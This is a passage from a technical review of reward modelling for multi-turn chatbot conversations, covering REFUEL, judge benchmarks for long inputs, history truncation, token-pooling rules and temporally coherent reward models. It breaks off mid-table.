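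Their method, REFUEL, generates new conversations with the current policy. It picks a turn at random, creates a second continuation from that turn, and asks a reward model to score both finished conversations. Let π_t be the policy before the update, π the policy after it, and η a number that sets the size of the step. Training minimises:

loss = ( (1/η) [ln(π(y|s)/π_t(y|s)) − ln(π(y′|s)/π_t(y′|s))] − [R(C) − R(C′)] )²

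If conversation C scores 0.7 points higher and η is 1, the loss for this pair reaches zero when the policy has roughly doubled the likelihood of reply y relative to y′, since e^0.7 is about 2. The policy therefore learns how to reply at one turn from the outcome of the whole conversation. REFUEL then repeats the process with the updated policy, so the labels don't stay tied to an old policy.

Gao and colleagues also tested versions that used stored histories or trained only on the last turn. All four versions in the table started from Llama 3 8B and used the same type of update. A larger Llama model simulated the user. The figures are win rates against the original Llama 3 8B on 500 test conversations, as judged by GPT-4.

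| | History from stored conversations | History from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the last turn only | 51.5% on average, 48.4% at turn 5 | 54.2% on average, 57.8% at turn 5 |
| Train on any turn | 54.2% on average, 54.6% at turn 5 | 56.6% on average, 58.6% at turn 5 (REFUEL) |

Using current histories adds about 2.5 points to the average whether training uses only the last turn or any turn, and training on any turn adds about as much with either kind of history. The benefit of current histories is larger by turn 5, which is consistent with a mismatch that grows as the policy writes more of the conversation. At turn 1, where there is no earlier reply, the version with stored histories and last-turn training has the highest win rate of the four, at 60.0%. The standard error for a single turn is about 2 points, so the small differences are uncertain. When Gao and colleagues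 also used stored data for the final replies, the average fell to 46.7%, below the original model.

The pattern was less regular in a second experiment, where the user's questions came from existing datasets and didn't change in response to the chatbot. REFUEL again had the highest win rates, 82.8% on Anthropic's HH data and 79.6% on UltraInteract. But on UltraInteract, training on any turn with stored histories reached only 34.4%, compared with 70.4% for training on the last turn, so training on more turns can evidently do harm when the histories are out of date.

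REFUEL also relies on existing reward models to score complete conversations. Gao and colleagues say that reward models give accurate feedback for whole conversations but not for single turns. Accuracy on whole conversations is doubtful for a model trained on the usual preference pairs, which differ only in the final reply. Such a model may score conversation B highly because its final list is good, and REFUEL would then penalize the factory reset too little.

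A history-conditioned reward model could have the same kind of mismatch as the policy. It trains on preference pairs with histories from older chatbots, then scores replies that follow a newer chatbot's histories. A final-pair model mostly avoids this because it doesn't read those histories. The REFUEL experiments didn't measure reward model accuracy, so they can't show whether the mismatch outweighs the benefit of reading the history.

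### Finding the turn with the error

Credit assignment would be easier if a judge could read a conversation and identify the reply that went wrong. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM judges on this task. The researchers generated pairs of conversations about the same document and put one flaw in one turn of the worse conversation. In some pairs, the assistant contradicts an earlier answer or forgets an instruction from the start of the conversation. In others, the flaw is visible in a single exchange, such as an evasive answer or an unnecessary refusal. A judge gets credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and which of seven types of flaw that turn contains.

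Tang and colleagues generated 1,200 pairs in machine learning, biomedicine and finance. Automated checks reduced these to 821. They then removed pairs on which all judges had the same result, pairs that human reviewers flagged, and the hardest 5% of the rest, which left 652.

Elo ratings, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula, place the 21 judges and the conversation pairs on one scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating of any judge, 1959, and gpt-oss-20b the lowest, 762. For a conversation pair rated 1360, about halfway between them, the ratings predict that Gemini 3.1 Pro would give a fully correct answer 97% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 3%. The order of the judges changed little when they no longer had to name the type of flaw. The weakest judges labeled too many flaws as evasion, exceeding the true share by up to 41.6 percentage points.

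GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations, which seems to have helped it as a judge. When Tang and colleagues generated new pairs with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges barely changed. The researchers also read 120 pairs drawn before the final filtering and found problems in 17, mostly in the hardest ones. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes were therefore probably errors in the labels.

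A scalar reward model doesn't identify the bad turn, but a developer could look for it by scoring both conversations after every turn and finding where the scores start to differ. This requires extra scoring, and it works only if the reward model gives meaningful scores to unfinished conversations. The test should also include pairs in which the assistant recovers later, because if a model reacts mainly to the latest reply, the difference in scores would appear at the bad turn but disappear after the next good reply.

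## Long histories and truncation

Most of the experiments so far used short contexts. Meta's own preference examples averaged about 800 tokens, and even HH-RLHF conversations are rarely long. But some users keep a single conversation going for weeks, and its history can reach tens of thousands of tokens. A reward model may judge such conversations less accurately because there is more text to read. The history may also exceed the model's input limit, so the developer has to decide what to leave out.

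### Accuracy as the input grows

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for long inputs, Long-RewardBench, and a method for training judges to handle them. Each of the benchmark's 1,900 items has a question, a context of up to 128,000 tokens and two to four replies. The task is to pick the better of two replies in 1,000 items and to rank the replies in the other 900.

The questions come from existing datasets with reference answers. Several language models answered each question, and an automatic measure, such as word overlap with a reference summary, determined which answer was better. In half of the 1,000 pairs, the answers come from different models. In the other half, the same model wrote both answers, but before it wrote the worse one, the researchers either added 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of distracting text to the context or removed 4,000 to 32,000 tokens from it.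 These answers should be similar in style, so the pairs should be harder to judge from the replies alone.

In a first test, Tang and colleagues gave four LLM judges synthetic reasoning problems and questions about single documents, with 150 pairs at each length. Below 1,000 tokens, most judges did well, and the best came close to 100% on the document questions. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below 50%, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths.

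The results for the full set of pairs are more mixed. In the table, "Con-J" refers to Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a small model fine-tuned to write verdicts with reasons, and "trained" means trained with the LongRM method.

| | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J | 65.4% | 55.0% | 27.4% | 16.8% | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Con-J, trained | 65.4% | 55.4% | 54.8% | 48.2% | 52.6% | 73.9% |
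| Qwen3-8B | 53.9% | 48.2% | 34.9% | 23.4% | 44.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 60.3% | 51.8% | 55.5% | 53.3% | 64.7% | 87.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 59.7% | 44.5% | 32.8% | 45.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4% | 57.1% | 59.6% | 64.2% | 69.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (proprietary) | 57.9% | 49.0% | 57.5% | 56.5% | 64.7% | 80.9% |

Tang and colleagues tested 12 judges without applying their own training to them. Nine scored above 50% at 4,000 tokens, so performance did not generally collapse at that length. As the context grew, Con-J fell from 65.4% to 0.8%, while Qwen2.5-72B rose from 61.4% to 80.8%.

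The higher scores on longer contexts are more likely due to the different kinds of questions in each column than to length making judging easier. In the whole benchmark, 107 of the 445 shortest items are about safety. None of the 265 longest are, and 119 of them ask about a single document. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.9% on safety pairs and 65.4% on document and other long-context questions, so a change in the mix could raise its accuracy even if length had no effect. Pairs in which both answers come from the same model also appear only at 16,000 tokens and above. Comparing judges within a column is therefore safer than following one judge along a row, but an average column has only about 170 pairs, which gives a standard error of nearly 4 points.

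### Invalid answers

Con-J's score of 0.8% is much more likely to reflect a lack of usable verdicts than bad judgment alone, since guessing would get about half the pairs right. Tang and colleagues found that judges often broke the required answer format on long inputs, or wrote an explanation that contradicted their verdict. Con-J also has a native limit of 32,000 tokens, although its accuracy had already dropped to 27.4% at 16,000. Gemma's scores of zero from 16,000 tokens onwards suggest that it returned no valid answers.

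If v is the share of pairs with a valid verdict and a is the accuracy on those pairs, then:

measured accuracy = v × a

If a judge's valid verdicts are all guesses, a measured accuracy of 0.8% means that only 1.6% of its verdicts were valid.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests fast "System-1" decision models as replacements for LLM judges. One of its examples separates the effect of a model's input limit from the quality of its judgment. Two of the models, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, accept at most 32,000 tokens and rejected most of the longer items in Long-RewardBench. Their overall accuracy was about 46%, which looks worse than guessing, but on the items they answered it was 73.8% and 70.4%. A developer who saw only the overall figure might try to improve the models' judgment when they mainly need a larger input limit.

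A scalar reward model returns a number for any input it can process, so it can't break an answer format. This may be why scalar models did comparatively well on Long-RewardBench. Before any LongRM training, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model chose correctly in about 72% of the 1,000 pairs, compared with 63% for Qwen2.5-72B and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are averages across tasks, weighted by the number of pairs in each.

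However, a reward model that did not use the context would also be unaffected by its length. Dou and colleagues' deletion test suggests that replies alone can account for much of a scalar model's accuracy. Tang and colleagues did not test the models without the context. They also didn't split the scalar models' results by length, so we can't tell whether accuracy falls on the longest inputs.

### Training judges on long inputs

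Strong language models are themselves unreliable judges of very long inputs, which makes it difficult to label long training examples. The LongRM method has a strong model label a short version first:

1. Find the passages that matter for judging the replies and remove the rest of the context.
2. Have a strong model judge the replies using only those passages.
3. Put the removed passages back until the context reaches the target length, and keep the judgment from step 2 as the label.
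4. Fine-tune the judge on these examples, mixed with ordinary short ones.

The second stage of training deals with contradictions between verdicts and explanations. Several strong models score each reply separately and explain their scores. A variant of DPO then trains the judge to favour an explanation that agrees with the majority over two that don't. The two stages take at most 36 hours in total for each judge on eight A100 GPUs.

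The method raised Con-J's accuracy at 128,000 tokens from 0.8% to 73.9% but barely changed it at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. From 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the trained Con-J scored between 48.2% and 54.8%, about what a judge would get by guessing if all its answers were valid. Much of the gain could therefore come from learning to return a valid verdict. The pairs at 128,000 tokens may also be easier, since Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on them without this training. Qwen3-8B's scores of 64.7% at 64,000 tokens and 87.0% at 128,000 are better evidence of improved judgment.

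Accuracy on short inputs mostly held up. On RewardBench, Con-J went from 84.4% to 84.3% and Llama 3.1 8B from 70.6% to 73.1%, though Qwen3-8B fell from 81.5% to 78.1%. Tang and colleagues also tried two simpler ways to extend Con-J's input limit. One was to stretch its position encoding, which marks each token's position, and the other was ordinary fine-tuning on long text. Both improved accuracy somewhat on long inputs but lowered it on short ones much more than the LongRM method did.

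Scalar reward models improved only slightly. Average scores on Long-RewardBench, including the ranking tasks, rose by 2.9 points for one model and 2.3 for Skywork-Reward-V2. Almost all of Skywork's gain came from ranking. Its accuracy on pairs, weighted as before, rose only from 71.9% to 72.1%, because losses on summaries, safety and other tasks offset a gain of 9.6 points on long-context questions. Tang and colleagues suggest that scalar models need more long training data than these had.

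### Long conversations

The contexts in Long-RewardBench are mainly documents, code and collections of examples. Conversations differ because later messages can revise earlier ones. A user may raise a budget or withdraw an instruction, so a judge that finds the relevant message can still be wrong if it misses a later correction.

The same research group tested this more directly in *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which gave 13 LLM judges 2,400 tasks with contexts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. In 800 of these tasks, the context was a conversation, sometimes with hundreds of turns. A language model had read the conversation in pieces, kept notes and used them to answer a question. The researchers made a worse version by skipping some updates to the notes. The judge read the conversation and both versions, each with its notes and answer, and chose the better one.

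Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest accuracy on these conversations, 68.3%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 67.1%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 51.0%. Claude's accuracy was much higher when judging notes for long writing tasks (87.1%) and about the same on reasoning over long texts.

Accuracy did not always decline with length in Tang and colleagues' results across all tasks, although they say that it always does. Claude scored 70.9% at 8,000 tokens, 79.7% at 16,000 and 68.8% at 128,000. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 65.4% to 35.8%, while Qwen2.5-7B rose from 28.9% to 45.6%. Tang and colleagues counted answers they couldn't parse as wrong, so the scores below 50% again partly reflect invalid output.

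More recent judges seem to stay accurate on long inputs. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, GPT-5.6 scored about 81% on Long-RewardBench at every length. Kev-4B, one of the decision models, matched the LLM judges at 4,000 tokens with 78.0%, but its accuracy fell by about 20 points at 8,000. Long inputs are therefore still a concern for developers who want to use a small model, as they often would when scoring many replies during training.

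### Cutting a conversation to fit

When a conversation exceeds the input limit, truncation can do more damage than the extra length would have done. In a longer version of the peanut example, the user mentions the allergy in the first message, and the context has reached 4,600 tokens by the time they ask for a snack idea. Reply A suggests peanut butter in 400 tokens, bringing the conversation to 5,000. Reply B suggests yoghurt and fruit in 40 tokens. The reward model accepts at most 2,048 tokens.

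**Cutting from the right** keeps the first 2,048 tokens. This preserves the allergy but removes the snack request and both replies, including the token at the end of the reply where a model like Eurus-RM would compute the score. The inputs for A and B are then identical and must get the same score, so the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69, whatever the model's weights are. The pair therefore provides no training signal, but training may continue without an error message. In best-of-N selection, all the candidates would tie.

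**Cutting from the left** keeps the last 2,048 tokens, including the request and the full reply, but deletes the mention of the allergy. In this comparison, the reward model then can't take the allergy into account, just like a final-pair model, even though it still reads some recent turns.

Left truncation can also give the two replies different contexts. Reply A leaves room for 1,648 tokens of context, while the shorter reply B leaves room for 2,008. If the user mentioned the allergy again 1,800 tokens before the reply, that reminder would be in B's input but not in A's, and the model would score A, the dangerous reply, without the warning. Because the contexts differ, the Bradley-Terry loss also no longer cancels the amount that the model adds to each score for the context alone. A developer can avoid both problems by cutting the context to 1,648 tokens for both replies. In best-of-N selection,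 the longest candidate should determine how much context all the candidates get.

Cutting between messages is also sensible, because a cut in the middle of one can remove the marker that identifies the speaker, and the model may then read the user's words as the assistant's. If the cut removes the marker at the start of the input, the program should put it back. Dou and colleagues' reward model attended heavily to that marker, so leaving it out might change the scores.

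Their deletion test suggests that losing the first half of the context does little harm on average in HH-RLHF, but the first half of a much longer conversation may contain several instructions that still apply. *SEQUOR*, the benchmark for constraints in long conversations, uses a sliding window when the history exceeds a chatbot's limit. Such a window normally keeps the latest text and drops the oldest. A chatbot could then break an early constraint because the constraint was no longer in its input, and a reward model with the same window couldn't penalise the violation.

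**Dropping long examples** from the training data, as Li and colleagues did for MUSIC, avoids inputs damaged by truncation, but it also removes many of the examples from which a reward model could learn to use history. Suppose that 20% of 10,000 preference pairs exceed the limit, and that history determines the better reply in 40% of the long pairs but only 10% of the short ones. Each group then has 800 history-dependent pairs, so dropping the long pairs removes 20% of the data but half of the history-dependent pairs.

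Truncation causes another problem for whole-conversation models, because the label may depend on a turn no longer in the input. If left truncation removes the factory-reset advice in the Wi-Fi example, B has the clearer final list in the remaining text, but A is still labeled as better. Training on this pair could teach the reward model to prefer less clear lists.

A limit of "2,048 tokens" in a training script can therefore mean several different things. Before using a training library, a developer should check:

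- whether the limit covers the context and reply together or applies to each separately;
- which end the library cuts;
- whether it drops long examples instead;
- whether it cuts both candidates' contexts at the same place.

The settings may not make all of this clear. Running a few long pairs through the library's preprocessing and converting the tokens back into text shows whether the last request, both replies and the final marker are still there.

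### Choosing which parts of the history to keep

The simplest alternative to truncating from one end is to keep the first and latest turns. In the peanut example, this preserves both the allergy and the snack request. Siro and colleagues' results support keeping the opening request, but they tested crowdworkers, not reward models. No number of recent turns is reliably right, since the 25-sentence window that worked best in the 2018 study probably reflected the length of its dialogues.

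Keeping only the first turn and the last few turns fails when something important happens in the middle. If a laptop buyer sets a $900 limit in turn 1 and raises it to $1,500 in turn 3, truncation could keep the old limit and delete the new one. A reward model might then do better with no budget in its input than with the wrong one.

Another option is to keep all the user's messages and drop the assistant's earlier replies. Huang and colleagues showed that chatbots can copy errors from those replies, so leaving them out might remove a distraction. But if the user writes "The second one is not working", the reward model needs the assistant's list to identify which item the user means.

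**Retrieving relevant turns** could recover information from anywhere in the conversation. A search program compares a query with each earlier turn and adds the closest matches to the input. A query that includes the peanut butter from reply A is more likely to find the message about a peanut allergy than a query for "snack idea". But if the developer searches separately for each reply, A and B may again get different contexts. It would be better to give every candidate the combined set of turns found for all of them.

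*To Jev or Not to Jev* recommends retrieving or filtering passages before giving long inputs to a small decision model. It bases this on accuracy falling as inputs get longer, which makes the recommendation plausible but doesn't show how much retrieval would help. LongRM's data pipeline similarly labels examples from the most important passages, but the finished judge reads the full context.

In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave **summarised histories** to both scalar reward models and LLM judges, using 118 cognitive behavioural therapy cases with six sessions each. The input contained a summary of the client's history across sessions, a summary of the current session and the most recent turns. The model had to choose between the counsellor's original reply and one that a language model had written with a subtle flaw, such as not listening to the client.

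The best scalar reward model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, chose the original reply in 86.5% of pairs and picked it out of five replies 67.0% of the time. The average of the two measures rose from 75.8% in early sessions to 81.2% in late ones, so the growing history didn't seem to hurt accuracy. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as the model handling the accumulated context better.

Another explanation is that the model didn't need the context. The original replies came from counselling cases and the flawed ones from language models, so the model may have told them apart by style. Three licensed practitioners checked 200 pairs, and their majority vote agreed with 96% of the labels, which supports the labels but doesn't show that the summaries mattered. Every model received summaries, so the benchmark can't show whether full transcripts would have worked better or worse. A fair test would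 compare results on the same pairs with the full history, with the summary and with only the final exchange.

The evidence for summaries is stronger when models answer questions themselves. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested models in 100-turn conversations where the correct answer depends on a changing state, such as a running record that each turn may update. With the full history, accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns, even though the difficulty stayed constant. Replacing the history with a summary of the current state preserved accuracy. But a program had verified that summary, and no such program exists for an ordinary conversation about food or laptops.

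Checking summaries with an LLM judge may not work well either. In some *MemoryRewardBench* tasks, both sets of notes led to the right answer, but one had missed some updates. When the notes were a plain running summary, all 13 judges identified the better set less than half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on these summaries and 84.3% on notes from another system, which labels each entry with its topic. Tang and colleagues also compared notes with and without such labels and found that the labels consistently helped. For a reward model, a list headed "dietary restrictions", "budget" and "changes of mind" might therefore be safer than a paragraph of prose.

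The last method is to **rewrite the final message so that it stands alone**. For example, "Any snack ideas?" would become "Suggest a snack for someone with a peanut allergy." A final-pair model could then use the same rewrite to score every candidate reply without reading the history. The rewritten request also resembles the single-turn prompts that make up much of the usual training data.

The evidence for this is indirect. A good rewrite turns a remark from an earlier turn into an explicit criterion, and the off-the-shelf reward model that Pitis and colleagues tested did better with explicit criteria than with descriptions of the user's situation. But those criteria were correct, and a rewriting model might leave out the allergy or keep an instruction the user has withdrawn. A rewritten request also contains little information about the assistant's earlier behaviour, so the reward model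 could no longer detect that the assistant has opened ten replies with "Okay" or is about to contradict its own correct advice.

Summaries and rewritten messages can reduce the number of tokens the reward model reads, but another model has to read the history to write them.

### Shortening the reply

Shortening replies, unlike truncating the history, leaves the context intact. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2B into reward models using preference pairs that kept only the beginning of each reply. They tested the models on RewardBench.

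| Training data | Full replies | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |

Cutting the replies in the Skywork training data to 40% of their length left overall accuracy about the same, but accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0% and accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%. A chatbot developer might care more about the drop in chat accuracy than about the stable average.

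These results make right truncation look less harmful when it removes only the end of a reply. They don't apply to the 5,000-token example, where it removes the whole reply, or to deleting earlier turns. They also fit the evidence for the reply-only shortcut. If the first few sentences usually show which reply won, a reward model can usually pick the winner without checking whether the rest respects the conversation, such as whether a recipe adds peanuts in its last step. Qi and colleagues themselves warn that training on shortened replies may improve benchmark results while moving models further from what people want.

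Huang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Long-form RewardBench* that the accuracy of generative judges depended strongly on reply length, while scalar models were less affected by it.

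## How the tokens are pooled into one score

Pooling turns the transformer's token vectors into the single vector that the head scores. Some pooling rules work much less well when most of the tokens belong to the history, so the history can weaken the comparison between two replies even if it fits within the input limit.

### Five pooling rules

Suppose the context has n tokens and the reply has m. Let v_t be the vector of token t in the last layer, and let z be the pooled vector that goes into the head.

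- Last-token pooling uses the vector of the reply's last token: z = v_(n+m).
- End-of-sequence pooling adds a special end marker after the reply and uses the marker's vector: z = v_(n+m+1).
- Mean pooling averages all the vectors: z = (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_(n+m)) / (n + m).
- Max pooling takes the largest value at each position j in the vectors: z_j = max(v_(1,j), v_(2,j), …, v_(n+m,j)).
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average, z = Σ β_t v_t, with weights β_t = exp(u · v_t) / Σ_s exp(u · v_s). The vector u is learned in training, so some tokens can count more than others.

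Mean, max and attention pooling can also use the reply's tokens alone. In practice, last-token pooling and end-marker pooling are often the same, because many developers end every input with a marker and call that marker the last token. The code must also skip any padding after the marker, which Eurus-RM's code does with a mask.

Last-token pooling uses only the vector of the reply's last token, but under the causal attention that most of these models use, that token can attend to the whole conversation. The context's tokens can't attend to the reply, so two candidates that follow the same context have identical vectors for all n context tokens.

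### What a long history does to an average

Those identical vectors cause trouble for mean pooling. With a linear head, the score of an average is the average of the scores that the head would give each token separately. Let c be the average over the context tokens, and let a and b be the averages over the tokens of replies A and B. If both replies have m tokens, then:

r_A = (nc + ma) / (n + m)

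r_B = (nc + mb) / (n + m)

r_A − r_B = (m / (n + m)) × (a − b)

The context tokens' scores cancel when A and B are compared, but the tokens still count in the denominator. With n = 1,800 context tokens and m = 200 reply tokens, the factor m/(n + m) is 0.1. If A's reply tokens average 2 points more than B's, the gap between the two scores is 0.2, and the predicted probability that A wins is 0.55 instead of 0.88.

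This doesn't change which reply scores higher, and a reward model could restore the gap by making the head's weights ten times larger. But those weights would be far too large for short conversations, since the factor for the same replies is 0.8 after a context of 50 tokens. At the start of training, when all score gaps are small, a pair changes the head's weights roughly in proportion to the difference between its pooled vectors. So the pair with the long history has about an eighth as much influence as the pair with the short one, although it is more likely to show why history matters. The transformer could learn to compensate by producing larger differences after long contexts, but it would have to learn this from the same weakened pairs.

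Replies of different lengths add a second problem. Let f_A = m_A/(n + m_A) be reply A's share of all the tokens, and define f_B in the same way. Then:

r_A − r_B = f_A(a − b) + (f_A − f_B)(b − c)

The first term is the shrunken difference between the replies. The second term depends on the replies' lengths and on the context's average c, which no longer cancels.

In the long version of the peanut example, the context has 4,600 tokens, the peanut butter reply (A) has 400 and the yoghurt reply (B) has 40. A therefore makes up 0.08 of the tokens in its conversation, and B about 0.009. Suppose B's tokens average 2 points, A's average 1 and the context's average 0. A wins by 0.06 points, even though its tokens score lower than B's, because it has more of them raising the average. If the context's tokens average 3 points instead, B wins by 0.15. A user's politeness could therefore change which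 reply the reward model prefers by raising the context's scores.

Averaging over only the reply's tokens avoids both problems, because the difference is then a − b. Unlike a final-pair model, the reward model can still use the history, because the reply's tokens can attend to earlier turns.

A reply-only average can still hide a short but serious mistake. Suppose a 400-token recipe adds peanuts in its last 20 tokens. The vectors for the first 380 tokens can't reflect the mistake because it comes after them. If those tokens score 1 each and the last 20 score −10 each, the average is 0.45, which beats a safe reply that averages 0.4.

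Attention pooling over the whole input multiplies the gap by roughly the share of the weight that falls on the reply. If u starts near zero, all tokens get about the same weight, so with 1,800 context tokens and 200 reply tokens this factor again starts near 0.1, though training can then raise it.

Max pooling hides any difference between the two replies at positions in the vector where the context has the largest value. If the values were independent draws from one distribution, this would happen at n/(n + 2m) of the positions, or 82% in the same example. Real values aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that max pooling also gets worse as the history grows.

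### What the comparisons found

The earliest direct comparison, in *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (2023), is also the least favourable to alternatives to last-token pooling. Cheng, Xie and colleagues trained reward models from LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's HH data with four kinds of pooling. Last-token pooling had the highest accuracy throughout training and max pooling the lowest. The paper shows these results as curves without exact figures.

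Taking the score from the end-of-sequence token was clearly worse than taking it from the last ordinary token. Cheng and colleagues suggest that LLaMA had never learned what the end-of-sequence token meant, and that the training set, with fewer than 200,000 preference pairs, was too small for it to learn this. If so, the result may not apply to newer chat models, which usually learn such tokens before reward model training begins.

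The researchers limited inputs to 512 tokens and did not vary the length of the dialogue history. Their mean pooling covered all the tokens, so dilution by the context may have contributed to its lower accuracy. Of the truncation methods they compared, cutting from the right gave the worst results on the HH test sets, as one would expect if some cuts removed the scoring token.

A more recent comparison found almost no difference. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, present a reward model that scores several replies to a question about an image or video in one pass. They trained versions of it on 73,000 examples and averaged the results over six benchmarks:

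| Vector used for each reply | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last token | 64.8% |
| Mean | 64.6% |
| Combinations of the first and last token | 62.7% to 63.4% |

A gap of 0.2 points is too small to show whether the last token or the mean works better. The mean here appears to be taken over each reply separately, which would avoid the dilution described above. Yang and colleagues used single prompts, so they did not vary the length of a dialogue history either.

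In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) tested a mean over every token except padding, so a long context should dilute it. They trained each reward model on about 40,500 human preference pairs and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark of chat, maths, code and safety comparisons.

| Starting model | Last token | Mean of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 58.0% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.6% | 69.4% |
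| Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 67.3% |

Mean pooling is worse for one model, better for another and equal for the third. These results are consistent with the derivation, because most benchmark questions are probably short compared with their answers, which keeps the factor m/(n + m) close to 1.

Miao and colleagues propose combining the last token, the mean of the reply and attention pooling. A small network takes the prompt and the pooled vectors as input and sets the weight of each of the three resulting scores. With Qwen3-4B and some added transformer layers, this mixture reached 70.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 69.5% for attention pooling alone and 67.4% for the mean alone. The network gave the last token relatively little weight in every subject.

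Other tasks give conflicting results. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) reports a large advantage for the last token in best-of-N selection. By one automatic check, 35.2% of the original model's replies to Salad-Bench, a set of harmful requests, were unsafe. Selection with last-token scores lowered this to 17.7%, while averaging across tokens raised it to 43.4%. On another set, Do-Not-Answer, the two methods were almost equal by the same check (22.1% and 21.5%). They were also close in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), where the better one depended on the dataset.

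*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports the opposite result. It uses a language model's vectors to find the step at which an AI agent made a mistake. On one benchmark, averaging the vectors in each step located the mistake in 39.2% of cases, compared with 29.1% when using only the last token's vector. The paper attributes this to the last vector mostly reflecting what comes next. One would expect this from a model trained to predict the next token, so the result may not carry over to reward models.

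None of these comparisons shows how pooling performs as a dialogue gets longer. A developer could test this by taking pairs whose better reply doesn't depend on the history, adding more and more unrelated turns before them, and measuring accuracy under each pooling rule. Until someone does, the last token and the mean of the reply are reasonable choices, while the mean of the whole input has a known weakness with long histories.

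### Scores before the last token

With last-token pooling, training uses only the score at the final token, so the scores at earlier tokens are mostly noise. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) proposes temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), a training method that makes these earlier scores meaningful.

Under TCRM, the score partway through a reply should predict the score that the finished reply will get. Let r_k be the score after k tokens of a reply with K tokens. The target is:

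r_k = E[r_K | the context and the first k tokens of the reply]

Causal attention suits this well, because the score at token k depends only on the tokens up to that point. TCRM keeps the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the final scores and adds two terms for each reply:

lookahead = Σ (r_k − r_K)²

smoothness = Σ (r_k − r_(k+1))²

Both sums run over every token before the last. The lookahead term pulls each score towards the final one, and the smoothness term pulls it towards the next one. Training treats the later scores, r_K and r_(k+1), as fixed targets, so only the earlier score moves. In the main experiments, the lookahead term has a weight of 0.01 and the smoothness term has a weight of 0.1.

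Training on squared error leads the model to predict the expected score, because the mean minimises squared error. If half of the replies with a certain opening score 4 and half score 0, the best single prediction after that opening is 2.

Nikulkov trained models on the Skywork preference data and tested them on held-out pairs. "Halfway" in the table means the model had read only the first half of each reply.

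| Starting model | Full replies, standard → TCRM | Halfway, standard → TCRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% → 84.2% | 48.0% → 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% → 86.5% | 52.3% → 57.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% → 90.4% | 52.0% → 74.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% → 93.6% | 60.1% → 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% → 92.5% | 51.1% → 84.7% |

TCRM greatly improves accuracy on unfinished replies and leaves accuracy on full replies about the same. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 50% to 88.9%, but the standard version of the model that reached 88.9% already scored 60.1%. The first half of a reply is often enough to pick the winner, which fits the results of Qi and colleagues, who trained reward models on shortened replies.

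In one example, a reply lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but has 10 where 8 should be. The TCRM score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as correct numbers follow. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, and its F1 score combines accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. A version of TCRM trained on maths averaged 44.9 F1. The best comparable method trained without step labels scored 43.2, while a much larger model trained with them scored 78.3. TCRM trained on the general Skywork data scored only 23.7, so meaningful partial scores aren't enough to make a reward model good at finding errors.

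The method can also reduce the memory and time needed for reinforcement learning. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm, needs a value model to predict the final reward while a reply is still unfinished. A TCRM model already does this, and using one frozen model for both jobs reduced peak GPU memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with similar scores from a separate reward model. An LLM judge found no significant difference in quality between chatbots trained with TCRM and with the standard setup. However, that comparison used a version with a small trainable value model, which saved the same amount of memory but took 2% longer per step.

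The partial scores are only approximate predictions. Nikulkov found that their errors shrank as the model read more of the reply but remained correlated with the scores. Scores also often jumped at the end marker, because until then the reply could still introduce a mistake or supply a missing fact. This is a good reason to keep the marker in the input, provided the model has learned that it marks the end of the reply.

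A similar method could show where a whole-conversation score rises or falls, but all these experiments scored single replies of at most 1,024 tokens. A developer would need to train on whole-conversation labels and apply the extra terms across turns, where the expected score also depends on what the user will write next. A falling score would then mean that the conversation is more likely to end badly, which isn't quite the same as a bad reply. If users usually recover from a certain mistake, the score may barely change when the assistant makes it.

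### Combining scores from several turns

A developer can score each reply separately and combine the results instead of training a whole-conversation model. Suppose the two Wi-Fi conversations have four turns each, and a judge marks every reply out of 10. Conversation A gets 7, 8, 8 and 6. Conversation B gets 1 for the factory reset, then 7 and 8, and finally 9 for the clear list.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
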